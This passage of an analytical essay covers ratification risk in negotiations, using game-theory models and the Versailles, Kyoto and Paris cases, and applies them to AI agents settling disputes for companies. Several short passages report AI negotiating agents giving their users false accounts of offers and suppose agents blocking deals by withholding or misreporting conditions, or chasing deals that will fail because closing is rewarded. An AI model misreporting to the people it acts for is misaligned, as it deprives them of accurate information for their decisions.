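These refusals count as involuntary defections only if A's agent has no more information about the board's minimum than B does. In that case, it accepts $5 million in good faith and the board rejects half of its deals. If the agent has access to the minimum, it rejects B's offer itself, so there is no agreement to break. The averages in the table are the same either way, so counting only failed votes would miss much of the loss caused by a strict ratifier.

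### Why asking the ratifier first may not help

Kibris finds that, under certain assumptions, it does not help for the board to announce before the bargaining starts which deals it would accept.

In the model, every possible agreement is a point on a line. The foreign executive's favourite policy is at −1, the home executive's is at 0 and the status quo is at 1. The legislature's favourite policy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the legislature knows where. The legislature first sends both executives a message about its preferences. Sending the message doesn't directly affect the legislature's payoff. The executives then bargain, and the legislature votes for their agreement if it prefers it to the status quo.

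If the executives believed such messages, they would bring an honest, demanding legislature an agreement only just good enough to pass, so the legislature would do better to claim to be more demanding than it was. In the lawsuit, a board with a true minimum of $4.6 million would be offered $4.6 million if it announced that figure, but $5.4 million if it claimed that was its minimum. B's agent can work this out, so it ignores the announcement. Kibris proves that no message in the model conveys any information, so the executives bargain as if they had heard nothing.

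If the home executive is neutral about risk, the negotiators agree on 0, the executive's favourite policy. A legislature whose favourite policy is above 0.5 is closer to the status quo than to 0 and votes no, so the agreement fails half the time. A more cautious executive agrees to a policy closer to the status quo, which passes more often. But by Kibris's formula, the chance of failure stays above one third no matter how cautious the executive is. A company could try to get a similar effect by telling its agent to treat a rejected settlement as a serious failure. The agent would then hold out for more than it would otherwise have accepted.

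Two of these assumptions fit AI agents poorly. The first is that the other side hears everything, but a board normally instructs its agent in private. The second is that the executive wants something different from the legislature, but an AI agent is supposed to have no aims of its own. A board with a loyal, discreet agent could state its real minimum and have no reason to exaggerate.

The agents' discretion is currently the weaker point, and Liu's test showed how much a disclosed limit can cost. A board that fears such a leak may give its agent an inflated minimum or none at all, which protects the price but leaves the agent unsure what the board will approve. Better confidentiality would therefore probably also reduce failed ratifications, because boards could safely tell their agents their real minimums.

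### When a deal needs several approvals

Every extra ratifier adds a chance of refusal. If two boards each independently have a 90% chance of approving a text, both approve it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). With five ratifiers, the figure is 59%. Five is not unusual for a large settlement, which might need approval from A's board, A's insurer, B's board, B's parent company and B's bank. For a 90% chance that all five approve, each would need an almost 98% chance of approving.

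This multiplication assumes that the decisions are independent, so that learning how one ratifier voted would not change the estimate for another. In practice, the decisions often depend on the same facts. If all five ratifiers rely on one law firm's opinion, they will tend to approve or refuse together, and the chance of success could be as high as 90%. If each has a different objection and no two ever refuse the same text, the chance falls to 50%. The second case may well apply to A and B on price, because the settlements that A's board likes least are the ones that B's board likes best.

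In the secret-limit example, a settlement is much less likely to take effect when both boards vote. Suppose the agents know only that A's minimum and B's maximum each lie between $4 million and $6 million, independently and with every amount equally likely. At $5 million, each board approves half the time, so the settlement takes effect only a quarter of the time. Without learning more about their boards, the agents cannot improve those odds by changing the price. At $5.5 million, for example, A's board approves 75% of the time but B's only 25%, so the chance of a settlement falls to about 19%.

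A formal approval may also depend on other, less visible approvals. Putnam describes farm trade talks between the United States and the European Community, in which each government on the Council of Ministers also had to win support at home, and a coalition government might need the agreement of each of its parties. In the United States, the major farm organisations had to agree, and they needed the support of important regions and interests. A rule that requires "one human on each side" will often lead to a similar series of approvals, because the person who signs will want to ask the legal and finance departments first.

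### Refusing in the hope of a better offer

A ratifier may also refuse a deal it likes if it expects a better one. Suppose A's board would accept $4.6 million, and B's agent offers $5 million without saying the offer is final. If the board refuses and B believes the offer was below the board's minimum, B concludes that the minimum is between $5 million and $6 million. By the same reasoning as before, B's best final offer is then $5.5 million, which is $0.9 million above the board's actual minimum instead of $0.4 million. The board should therefore expect to gain by refusing unless it thinks B is more than about 56% likely to walk away.

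B's agent can anticipate this too. If every board routinely refused the first offer, B would learn nothing from a refusal and would repeat its $5 million. But boards would then have no reason to refuse $5 million the first time. The likely result is that only some boards refuse offers they would be glad to have, and B can't tell which boards those are.

*Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2024) models this problem with a proposer who faces two voters. Each voter privately places either a high or a low value on having no deal. The proposer has one unit of money to share and at most two chances to get a proposal through. If the first proposal fails, the talks may end, so a voter who refuses it risks getting no deal.

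When both voters must agree, a first "no" makes a voter look hard to satisfy, and the proposer responds with a better second offer. The voters therefore demand more, and first proposals fail more often. When one vote is enough, a voter who says no risks being left out of the deal, because the proposer can win the other vote instead. Voters then have no incentive to look tough, so they are more likely to reach agreement in the first round.

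Requiring approval from a human on each side works like a unanimity rule, since one company cannot replace the other's board with a more agreeable one. The incentive to reject is different in a settlement with hundreds of creditors, where a majority can bind the rest, because a creditor who blocks the first offer may lose out to other creditors in the next.

In Humphreys's model, B could calculate an opening offer that the patient board would accept. When limits are private, B has to guess, and the board sometimes refuses.

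A ratifier who knows the other side's politics can better judge when rejecting a deal might win further concessions. Putnam observes that a proposal may lie well inside the other side's win-set, so that side could concede more and still win approval. Voting no is then a reasonable gamble, and he suggests that Senator Lodge may have been making it when he opposed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. An AI agent that reveals that its own board would easily approve a settlement therefore gives the other board a reason to reject it.

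Negotiators can also arrange a refusal. Putnam mentions submitting a trial agreement to one's ratifier just to prove that it will fail. This is difficult for a government, but A's agent could send its board a draft at $4.7 million within minutes and forward the rejection to B. Because this is so easy, B should probably give the rejection little weight.

### Failed votes and broken promises

B can see that the board refused the deal, but not why. The board may really have thought $5 million too low, it may be hoping for $5.5 million, or A's managers may have asked it to get them out of the deal, which would be a voluntary defection.

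If a side has already spent money or effort preparing for a deal, that is some evidence of good faith. Turkey had prepared its ports for the Americans, and less than a month before the vote its parliament had agreed to admit an advance party to modernise ports and airfields. The head of the Turkish negotiating team later wrote that this first vote misled both sides by raising false expectations. After the defeat, the government discussed submitting the agreement again. A government that wanted the deal to fail is unlikely to have done all this. Settlements between AI agents will often lack such evidence, because neither firm needs to spend much before the vote.

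B could ask for other evidence, such as the board's minutes or the instructions that A gave its agent. But A's managers could write the instructions expecting B to read them, and tell the directors the real plan by phone. A vote by people who did not instruct the agent, such as shareholders or an outside insurer, would be more convincing.

Suspicion can damage later talks even when the refusal was honest. Putnam believes involuntary defection harms cooperation as much as voluntary defection. At Bonn, the negotiators worried less about cheating than about whether each leader could keep his commitments, and Carter stressed afterwards that they had been careful not to promise too much. In 1985–87, the German government feared that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to keep even a sincere promise to cut the budget deficit. This fear seriously hindered economic coordination.

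When A's board overturns an agreement that A's agent signed, B may conclude both that A is hard to satisfy, which could raise B's next offer, and that A's agent cannot deliver, which makes the next agreement worth less. If A's agent turns down an offer, B learns only that A is demanding. A company that wants to look tough therefore does better to have its agent refuse during the talks than to let its board refuse afterwards.

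A negotiator benefits from a record of getting deals ratified. Putnam credits part of Robert Strauss's success as the American negotiator in the Tokyo Round of trade talks to his proven ability to get agreements approved at home. He leaves open how much a negotiator's reputation depends on that of the body he represents, and vice versa. For AI agents, most of the reputation will probably belong to the company, because thousands of firms may use the same model, a firm can replace its agent overnight, and the other side will remember which firm refused to sign.

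### Would AI negotiators know their own ratifiers better?

Human negotiators set a low standard for judging their own side's politics. Peter Evans, who edited a volume of case studies with Putnam and Harold Jacobson, had expected negotiators to understand their own side much better than the other. But in a passage that Kibris quotes, he found "no evidence in our cases" that they estimated domestic politics substantially more accurately than the other side's politics.

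An AI agent can read every settlement the board has considered and ask a question at any point in the talks. It also has no fee at stake, unlike the lawyers in Kibris's example, who take a share of the winnings and may want to settle just to avoid preparing for trial, even when the settlement is bad for the client. But an agent sees only what people write down or tell it, and a director's private quarrel with the chief executive may decide the vote.

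Consultation seems to improve results. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations and found that agents with an active user earned 13.7% more on average than agents with only a written description of the user's preferences. If the user took part normally in the opening consultation but then sent only stock replies, such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain was 7.0%. If the user sent stock replies throughout, the gain disappeared. This supports talking to ratifiers early, but higher earnings aren't evidence that an agent can predict a refusal. A language model played the users, and it may well be more predictable than a board of directors.

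Agents also sometimes gave their users false reports. In one example from Pan and colleagues, an agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. A ratifier who agrees to a deal based on such a report may withdraw after reading the actual text, in which case the agent's own mistake would have made its forecast of approval wrong.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares how language-model agents bargain over supply contracts with what game theory prescribes when firms have private information. It lists accepting a contract that is worse for the firm than no contract as one way an agent can destroy value. Any attentive ratifier would refuse such a deal, so agents that avoided this error would have fewer deals rejected. But avoiding it requires only a sound grasp of the firm's finances, whereas the Turkish vote failed over things that were much harder to calculate.

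A direct test would ask AI agents to estimate the probability of approval before each vote. Researchers would then compare those estimates with real managers' decisions and with forecasts by human negotiators who had the same information. Without such a comparison, we don't know whether AI agents would suffer more involuntary defections than people do.

Even with a large archive of past votes, an agent may be unable to predict whether its ratifiers will approve a new settlement. Suppose A's agent has only ever brought its board settlements of $5 million or more, and the board has approved them all. The agent cannot tell from those votes whether the board would accept $4.7 million. It can ask, but directors who have never faced the choice may not know. The only sure way to find out is to bring them a real settlement at $4.7 million, at the risk that they refuse it after B has agreed.

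## Why did the United States never ratify the Treaty of Versailles?

President Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919, but the Senate twice refused to approve it. The treaty made peace with Germany after the First World War and contained the Covenant of the League of Nations, an organisation of states that Wilson hoped would prevent another such war.

The treaty needed the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 33 could block it if all 96 voted. Wilson was a Democrat and the Republicans had won control of the Senate in 1918, so he needed votes from both parties. Yet he took no senators to the peace talks, which offended the Senate, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*. According to a handout from Dearborn Public Schools (2017), he also published results of the conference before discussing them with the Senate's Foreign Relations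 Committee, and he called the committee's Republican chairman, Henry Cabot Lodge, and Lodge's allies "contemptible, narrow, selfish, poor little minds".

### A warning from 39 senators

Wilson presented a first draft of the Covenant in Paris on 14 February 1919, then sailed home to explain it. On 26 February he dined with members of the Senate and House committees on foreign affairs. Lodge complained that Wilson answered questions for two hours "and told us nothing", according to the U.S. Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations*, an account of Lodge's memoir.

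On 2 March, Lodge invited two other senators to his home to draft a resolution, as Constituting America's *Henry Cabot Lodge Senate Debate Of 1919 & The Treaty Of Versailles* recounts. The resolution, known as the Round Robin, opposed the League in the form Wilson had brought back and asked for peace with Germany to come first. Thirty-nine senators and senators-elect signed it, six more than the number needed to block a treaty. Wilson replied in a speech in New York that the League and the treaty were inseparable, then went back to Paris. He knew almost four months before he signed the treaty that the Senate would not accept the draft as it stood.

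### What the Senate's opposition did for Wilson in Paris

Critics had objected that the draft did not mention the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy against European interference in the Americas. They also objected that it did not expressly keep the League out of domestic matters, let members withdraw, or protect Congress's power to decide on war. Wilson told senators in August that the conference had accepted "every suggestion of the United States", according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919). The final text named the Monroe Doctrine, excluded domestic questions, and gave members a right to withdraw. On the war power, he argued that the League's council could only give advice, which Congress was free to reject.

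By Wilson's own account, the changes only stated what everyone had already assumed, so the other governments gave up little. The episode therefore seems to be weak evidence of the leverage that the Schelling conjecture predicts, even though Wilson could point to 39 signatures.

Wilson was also trying to win over the senators he was speaking to, and he left out what he had conceded. In April, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, withheld support for the Monroe Doctrine clause while pressing for limits on American naval building. Wilson's adviser Edward House then gave the British assurances about the naval programme. Because Wilson needed to reopen a draft that the others had already accepted, they could ask for something in return.

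The French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, had a different reason to worry about the Senate. He wanted the Rhineland, the German territory nearest France, as a barrier against another invasion. On 14 March, the day Wilson returned to Paris, he and Lloyd George offered Clemenceau a military guarantee (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *A Mad President Breaks the Atlantic Alliance*, 2025). If Germany attacked France, Britain and the United States would immediately come to France's aid. According to the historian Harold Nelson, Lloyd George meant this to replace the French plans for the Rhineland, but Clemenceau accepted the offer while still demanding physical guarantees.

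Clemenceau obtained a fifteen-year occupation of the left bank of the Rhine. Tocqueville 21's *Clemenceau* notes that the Allies could delay their withdrawal if the guarantees against German aggression proved insufficient, for example because the American guarantee had not been ratified. France would probably have wanted an occupation anyway, but the provision for delay suggests that Clemenceau did not fully trust Wilson to win the Senate's consent and asked for compensation. The Senate's opposition therefore helped Wilson obtain wording that the other powers could easily concede, but it also made the American guarantee, his most valuable promise, worth less.

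### Lodge's reservations

Wilson delivered the treaty to the Senate on 10 July 1919. Public opinion overwhelmingly favoured ratification, and 32 state legislatures had passed resolutions supporting it, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian.

The main dispute was over Article 10 of the Covenant, in which League members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against external aggression. Opponents argued that it gave Congress's power over war to the League. Wilson answered that the obligation was moral rather than legal, and that the council needed a unanimous vote even to give advice. He refused to drop the article because, he told the committee, the League would be "hardly more than an influential debating society" without it.

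Lodge proposed fourteen reservations, which are statements that limit what a country accepts when it ratifies a treaty. Under the reservation on Article 10, the United States would have no obligation to defend another country with its forces or resources unless Congress accepted one in that particular case. This was close to what Wilson said the article already meant. But Lodge wanted it in the resolution of ratification, while Wilson would accept interpretations only in a separate statement.

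Wilson's objection was partly practical. He argued that if the Senate's wording became part of the ratification, every other government would have to agree to it, including the German assembly at Weimar, and other countries would then add their own reservations. His concern follows from the rule that all sides must ratify the same text, but Lodge's resolution asked for less than Wilson feared. Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 70* records that on 7 November senators voted 48–40 to require acceptance by three of the four principal Allies (Britain, France, Italy and Japan).

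By then Wilson was seriously ill. He had set out on a speaking tour on 3 September to win public support, collapsed in Colorado on 25 September, and suffered a massive stroke after returning to Washington. Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty* describes how he sent messages from his bedroom telling Democratic senators to hold firm against all reservations.

### The votes of November and March

The Senate voted on the treaty three times on 19 November 1919. The first two votes, separated by hours of procedural argument, were on the version with Lodge's reservations, and the third was on the treaty without reservations. *The Treaty of Peace with Germany in the United States Senate* (George Finch, 1920) gives the first and third counts below and the count from March. The second count comes from a contemporary press report in Utah Digital Newspapers.

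| Date | Version | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| 19 November 1919 | With reservations, second attempt | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| 19 March 1920 | With revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |

In January, five Democrats and four Republicans met for two weeks to seek a compromise on the reservations. Lodge and Gilbert Hitchcock, who was leading the Democrats' fight for the treaty, later published their statements about the failed talks in *Reservations to the Treaty of Peace With Germany* (1920). The Senate then took up the treaty again, and on 15 March it adopted a revised reservation on Article 10 by 56 votes to 26 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*).

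Just before the final vote, Lodge changed how the Allies would accept the reservations. The earlier text had required three of the four principal Allies to send notes of acceptance. The new text required every signatory to accept, but counted a government as accepting if it had not objected before the United States deposited its ratification. Senator Norris pointed out that the period for objecting had no fixed length, so a president could deposit the ratification before other governments had time to object. Lodge replied that a president would naturally allow them a reasonable time (Congressional Record, 1920).

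The vote that followed was 49–35, seven votes short of two thirds. Twenty-one Democrats and 28 Republicans voted for the treaty, and 23 Democrats and 12 Republicans voted against it, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Ratification Defeated* (1920). If seven of those 23 Democrats had voted yes, the count would have been 56–28, exactly two thirds.

### Was the win-set too small, or did Wilson refuse a deal inside it?

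The treaty that Wilson signed was outside the Senate's win-set. Only 38 of 91 senators voted for it without reservations, so it would have failed even under simple majority rule. In March 1920, a majority approved the version with reservations, but the vote fell short of the required two thirds. Some senators, whom contemporaries called irreconcilables, opposed the League in any form, which made two thirds harder to reach.

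But the November counts probably understate how many senators would have accepted the treaty in some form. Porter McCumber was the only Republican who voted for it without reservations, so nearly all the support for that version came from Democrats, most of whom had just voted against Lodge's version. Together, the supporters of the two versions made up well over two thirds of the Senate, but they disagreed about the reservations, and Wilson had told the Democrats not to compromise.

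Many of those Democrats might have accepted Lodge's terms if Wilson had let them. By Macmillan's account, Democratic senators urged him to accept the reservations because they left the essentials of the treaty intact, but he said the reservations cut out its heart. On the day of the March vote, Senator Robert Owen, a Democrat, told the Senate that every member of his party would vote for the resolution if they did not believe the President wanted it defeated. Owen was trying to win votes and may have exaggerated, but the resolution would have passed if seven of the 23 Democrats who voted no had switched.

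Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, Wilson would still have had to deposit the ratification, and he could have refused. Hitchcock called it "improbable" that the treaty would reach the President and improbable that he would accept it if it did. Senator King concluded that if the Senate did not kill the treaty, "the President will kill it". The Allies could also have objected to the reservations, but the treaty never got that far, so none of them had to respond formally.

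The evidence supports different explanations for the treaty's failure with and without reservations. Without reservations, it failed because the Senate would not approve it. By March 1920, the Senate could probably have approved a version with reservations, but Wilson preferred no treaty to that one. Putnam's categories of defection fit this second failure poorly. Wilson was not abandoning the agreement, since he wanted to carry out exactly what he had signed, but he stopped his supporters from approving a modified version.

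Lodge may share the blame. Milestone Documents' *Henry Cabot Lodge* describes him as willing to join a league without coercive powers and attributes the defeat to Wilson's refusal to accept the reservations. But Teaching American History notes that Lodge and Wilson detested each other, and if Lodge wanted the treaty to fail, he could have proposed reservations he expected Wilson to refuse. If he was instead holding out for better terms, as Putnam suggests he may have been, he overestimated how far Wilson would move.

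### What followed from the rejection

Britain and the United States had each signed a separate treaty of guarantee with France on the same day as the main treaty. Britain and France exchanged ratifications of theirs in November 1919, but the British guarantee would take effect only if the American one did, as Bonar Law had told the House of Commons. The Spectator (1919) reported grave anxiety in France that month. The Senate never voted on the American guarantee, so France lost both.

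Clemenceau had given way on the Rhineland in exchange for American and British promises to defend France against German attack. The Rhineland stayed German, though the Treaty of Versailles demilitarised it and let Allied troops occupy part of it for a limited period. The treaty came into force among the countries that ratified it, so France remained bound by its concession after it had lost the promised guarantees.

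The United States remained formally at war with Germany until 1921, when Congress ended the war with the Knox–Porter Resolution. The two countries signed a separate peace treaty that August. The League of Nations began work without the United States, and 63 governments eventually joined it.

Historians disagree about how much else followed from the vote. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* ranks it as the fifth-worst decision in American foreign policy. Those who think the vote changed a great deal can point to the guarantee to France, which Clemenceau believed was "enough to prevent war". Germany might well have hesitated to attack France if that meant fighting both Britain and the United States.

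American membership of the League is a weaker basis for the same argument. Wilson had said that Article 10 left Congress free to decide whether to act, so joining would not have committed the United States to fight. Other members also had doubts about the article, and Canada repeatedly tried to weaken it. The United States could have joined the League and still stayed out of the crises of the 1930s.

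### Wilson and an AI negotiator

An AI agent would not suffer a stroke or need to win an election, and it should have no feud with the people voting on its settlement. But party rivalry could still prevent ratification, because it also divided the senators themselves. If two groups of directors at firm A are fighting for control, one may vote down a good settlement to embarrass the other, whoever negotiated it.

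The Turkish government misjudged its parliament, but Wilson had seen 39 signatures against the League covenant as drafted by March 1919, and he knew by November which terms the Senate wanted. Better forecasting would not have solved his problem. An AI agent that had the same information and resisted changes to its draft as he did could have failed in the same way.

Wilson could refuse Lodge's terms because he led one of the parties in the Senate and took the last step in ratification. An agent that can only propose terms has neither power. Suppose A's board says it will approve $5 million if B also agrees to keep the settlement confidential. The agent's job is to take that condition to B and report the answer. It could still block the deal by failing to pass on the condition or by misreporting B's reply, as some agents did to their users in Pan and colleagues' tests. Letting the board and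 B's managers exchange conditional approvals directly would remove that risk.

Conditions on ratification would also be easier to handle than they were in 1919. Wilson feared long delays if dozens of governments had to consider the Senate's wording, whereas AI agents could circulate a revised text in minutes. The humans on the other side would still need time to read it, and they might add conditions of their own.

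A party could lose out as France did whenever a settlement consists of several documents with different ratifiers. Suppose A drops its claim against B in one agreement, and B's parent company promises in another to guarantee the payment. If the first takes effect before the parent's board votes, A may lose its claim and get no guarantee. The agents can prevent this by writing into both documents that neither takes effect until every ratifier has approved both.

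## Why did the United States never ratify the Kyoto Protocol?

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries. The United States helped write it and signed it in November 1998, but no president sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed the two-thirds majority that the Treaty of Versailles failed to win. Clinton's negotiators had the Senate's conditions in writing more than four months before they agreed to the text, whereas Wilson heard the senators' objections after he had brought home a draft.

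### The Senate's two conditions

In Berlin in 1995, the parties to the 1992 climate convention agreed to negotiate new emissions limits for developed countries and to ask for no new commitments from developing ones, including China and India. The American government accepted this "Berlin Mandate" against the advice of several members of Congress, according to *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010).

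The Senate replied on 25 July 1997 with a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) set two conditions for signing any new climate agreement:

- If the agreement limited developed countries' emissions, it also had to contain "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries within the same compliance period.
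- The agreement must not seriously harm the American economy.

The Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The resolution had no legal force, but it left little doubt about the Senate's win-set, the set of agreements it would approve. Even if all five absentees had backed a treaty that broke the resolution's conditions, 62 other senators would have had to change their minds to reach the 67 votes needed for approval.

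Supporters wanted to send "a clear and unambiguous signal", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). Byrd later said that he had meant to strengthen the American negotiators, who could point to Congress "looking over their shoulders". His reasoning matches the Schelling conjecture.

### A plan to agree first and ratify later

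By September 1997, American officials no longer expected to meet the condition on developing countries at Kyoto. The U.S. State Department's *Getting to Success in Kyoto* proposed that governments first conclude an agreement without the developing-country commitments, then negotiate those commitments separately. The administration would not submit the first agreement to the Senate until it had the second.

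*Kyoto Redux?* (Wampler, 2009) summarises a memorandum on how the White House adopted a similar plan that month, largely because of Byrd–Hagel. Under the plan, American negotiators would make tougher demands of developing countries, expect them to refuse, and then offer the same demands as the agenda for the next round of talks.

Byrd rejected this approach in a letter to Clinton in late November. He argued that once developed countries bound themselves, they would lose "crucial negotiating leverage" over the others. Clinton's advisers Sperling, McGinty and colleagues reported the letter to him in *Kyoto* (1997), a memorandum dated 30 November. They added that there was "no prospect" of developing countries accepting binding targets at the conference, and asked Clinton whether he could accept a deal that only let those countries volunteer for targets and promised further talks.

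### What the delegates agreed at Kyoto

The conference adopted the Protocol on 11 December. *Climate Change* (Wickwire, 1997), a State Department cable to all American embassies, describes the result. The United States agreed to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level, the European Union to 8% below and Japan to 6% below, on average over 2008–2012. The Americans had arrived in Kyoto offering only a return to the 1990 level. But they persuaded the other countries to count six gases and the carbon that forests absorb, and they estimated that this made the real effort close to their original offer. They also won emissions trading, which lets a country that exceeds its limit buy unused allowances from another.

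The administration could therefore argue that the Protocol would not seriously harm the economy, but it had no such argument about developing countries. China, India and others had defeated even the clause that would have let them volunteer for limits. Wickwire called that defeat "our greatest disappointment".

The Senate's veto seems to have helped the United States bargain with the Europeans. A German interviewee told Hovi and colleagues that the Americans used the Byrd–Hagel resolution as a bargaining chip while pressing for flexibility on emissions trading and forests. The veto did not sway China or India, which had already won their exemption in Berlin and would keep it even if the United States stayed out. A strict ratifier can help a negotiator win concessions only from a party that would be worse off without the deal.

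### From signature to rejection

The administration next had to decide when to sign. In *Signing Kyoto Protocol* (1998), Stern, McGinty and colleagues told Clinton that Byrd wanted him to wait. They warned that signing at once might provoke an early fight in the Senate, while waiting too long might isolate the United States among its allies and annoy environmental groups. They advised him to say that he would sign but to leave the date open. They acknowledged that he would almost certainly have to sign before the main developing countries had joined, because the Protocol was open for signature for only a year.

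At a follow-up conference in Buenos Aires in November 1998, Argentina's president announced that his country would accept a voluntary limit. The United States signed the protocol within 24 hours. The Environmental Defense Fund's *President Clinton Signs Climate Treaty* (1998) praised the decision, while the Heritage Foundation's *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress* treated it as an affront to the Senate. The text of Byrd–Hagel supported the critics on this point, since it set conditions for signing as well as for ratifying.

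Clinton left office without submitting the Protocol to the Senate. In March 2001, George W. Bush wrote to a group of senators that he opposed it because it exempted "80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the economy. These were the two objections in the Byrd–Hagel resolution. On 28 March he said he would not submit the Protocol to the Senate, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Doubtful on Timely Option to Climate Pact* reported.

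### Why sign a text that the Senate would refuse?

The officials' plans support the explanation that they hoped to change the deal later. They had designed the two-stage approach before Kyoto, they worked with Argentina on its target for a year after signing, and they were still seeking easier terms at The Hague in 2000. Byrd also gave them some encouragement. After the conference he praised the negotiators and declined to join threats to kill the treaty, according to the National Environmental Trust's *Kyoto Press & Field Briefing #11* (1997).

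But this was unlikely to work, because the administration first needed concessions from countries that had just refused much weaker ones, and then needed dozens of senators to change their position. A former American official told Hovi and colleagues that the White House knew that without developing countries, the treaty "was going to be shredded" in the Senate.

Concern about diplomatic standing helps explain why the officials risked an agreement without the Senate's support. The State Department paper warned of an "enormous political backlash", at home and abroad, if the talks collapsed, because Clinton and Vice President Al Gore had repeatedly called for success. Reaching an agreement would at least postpone the failure and shift the blame.

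Some of the people Hovi and colleagues interviewed went further and said that Clinton and Gore mainly wanted to look good to voters who cared about the climate. One American thought it suited Clinton that Congress would take the blame. But the researchers point out that a president who wanted to blame Republican senators would have sent them the treaty and made them vote it down. Another American interviewee saw no political gain in signing and said Clinton did it because he thought it was right.

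Hovi and colleagues put three explanations to 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers. The most widely supported, but also the most disputed, was that the administration had given up on winning Senate approval and wanted a "climate-friendly face". Somewhat fewer interviewees believed that other delegations had mistaken Byrd–Hagel for a bluff. The fewest believed that Europeans had preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it.

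The interviews took place about ten years after the conference, and many of the witnesses were foreigners judging American motives, so the documents from 1997 deserve more weight. They show that a week before Gore flew in, Clinton's advisers had already asked the president whether he would accept a real cut of 1% to 5% to close a deal. Several interviewees recalled that the American delegation held firm until Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible, but he was probably announcing a retreat that the White House had been preparing.

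### Was it involuntary defection?

The case does not fit well into either of Putnam's categories, involuntary and voluntary defection. It was not a clear involuntary defection, because the Senate never voted and Clinton's officials did not expect it to approve the text as it stood. Bush abandoned the Protocol on purpose, but this was not clearly a voluntary defection either, because he would probably have lost the Senate vote if he had wanted to keep it.

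The American signature makes more sense as a conditional one. The administration said publicly that it would accept no binding target until developing countries took part, and that condition was never met. However, the condition was not in the text, and not everyone believed it. One German interviewee said that most delegations thought a determined president could override the Senate. Another recalled the general reaction to Byrd–Hagel as "just another resolution", the kind that governments ignore.

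This misjudgement left the Europeans with a treaty built around emissions trading and other American proposals, which they had accepted partly to keep the United States in. France had faced a similar problem after the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles.

Kyoto is also a counterexample to Putnam's view that negotiators who know which agreements each side would ratify never propose one that will fail, since its negotiators gained something from the signature itself. An AI agent could also propose a settlement it expected to fail ratification if its developer or user rewarded it for closing deals rather than for deals that took effect.

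### How Russia got the deciding vote

The Protocol could take effect even if some signatories never ratified it. According to the United Nations treaty record, it would take effect 90 days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries that together produced at least 55% of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The American negotiators had sought a threshold that could be met without American ratification, and Wickwire's cable lists this among their successes.

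In the emissions figures the Kyoto conference adopted for this purpose, the United States accounted for 36.1% of the total, Russia for 17.4%, Japan for 8.5% and Australia for 2.1%.

| Developed countries that stay out | Share of emissions left | Does the Protocol take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | yes |
| United States and Japan | just over 55% | yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Australia | about 53% | no |
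| United States and Russia | 46.5% | no |

If the United States had ratified, the Protocol could have taken effect without Russia. Without the United States, the remaining countries could still meet the emissions threshold only if those that stayed out accounted for no more than another 8.9% of emissions, and Russia alone accounted for almost twice that. Australia also declined to ratify in 2002, but Japan and the European Union ratified, and by 2004 only Russia had enough emissions to close the gap. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the Protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

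The evidence that Russia was rewarded for its vote is mixed. Its most valuable benefit was a target equal to its 1990 emissions. Its emissions had fallen by about a third since then as Soviet industry collapsed, so it had a large surplus of allowances to sell. But the other countries agreed to that target in 1997, when they still expected the United States to join, so they cannot have offered it in exchange for a deciding vote.

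The forest rules are better evidence. At Marrakech in November 2001, eight months after Bush's rejection, the parties almost doubled the credit that Russia could claim for managing its forests, from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. President Putin said on the same day that the Europeans had met Russia halfway, and that this could only help Russia's attitude to Kyoto. His remark suggests a link between the trade deal and Kyoto, but the Europeans also obtained trade concessions and may have signed the deal for those alone.

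Some of what Russia received may also have been compensation, because the US withdrawal that made Russia's approval essential also made the Protocol worth less to Russia. The United States would probably have been the largest buyer of Russia's spare allowances.

The same thing can happen in any settlement with a threshold. Suppose AI agents negotiate a debt restructuring that takes effect once creditors holding 55% of the debt approve it. If a creditor with 36% refuses, another with 17% can block the deal and ask for better terms. The agents could reduce this risk by calculating in advance whose approval would become essential if each large creditor refused. At Kyoto, a threshold of 45% would have let the Protocol take effect without either the United States or Russia.

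### How the Paris Agreement avoided a Senate vote

Republican leaders in Congress had already promised to sabotage a new climate agreement when governments met in Paris to negotiate it in December 2015 (National Security Archive, 2015). President Obama's negotiators therefore wanted a text that he could accept without the Senate's consent.

The Paris Agreement obliges each country to set itself an emissions target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but it does not oblige any country to meet its target. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" make economy-wide cuts, which would have made these cuts a legal duty. The Americans objected, and on the last day the conference changed the word to "should". Obama's lawyers could then argue that the remaining duties were mostly procedural and were already covered by existing American law and the 1992 convention,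 which the Senate had approved. Obama accepted the agreement on his own authority in September 2016.

Because one president could join the Paris Agreement on his own authority, a later president could leave it the same way. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would withdraw, and it did so in November 2020, the earliest date the agreement allowed. President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. In total, the United States was a party for a little under nine years, in two separate periods.

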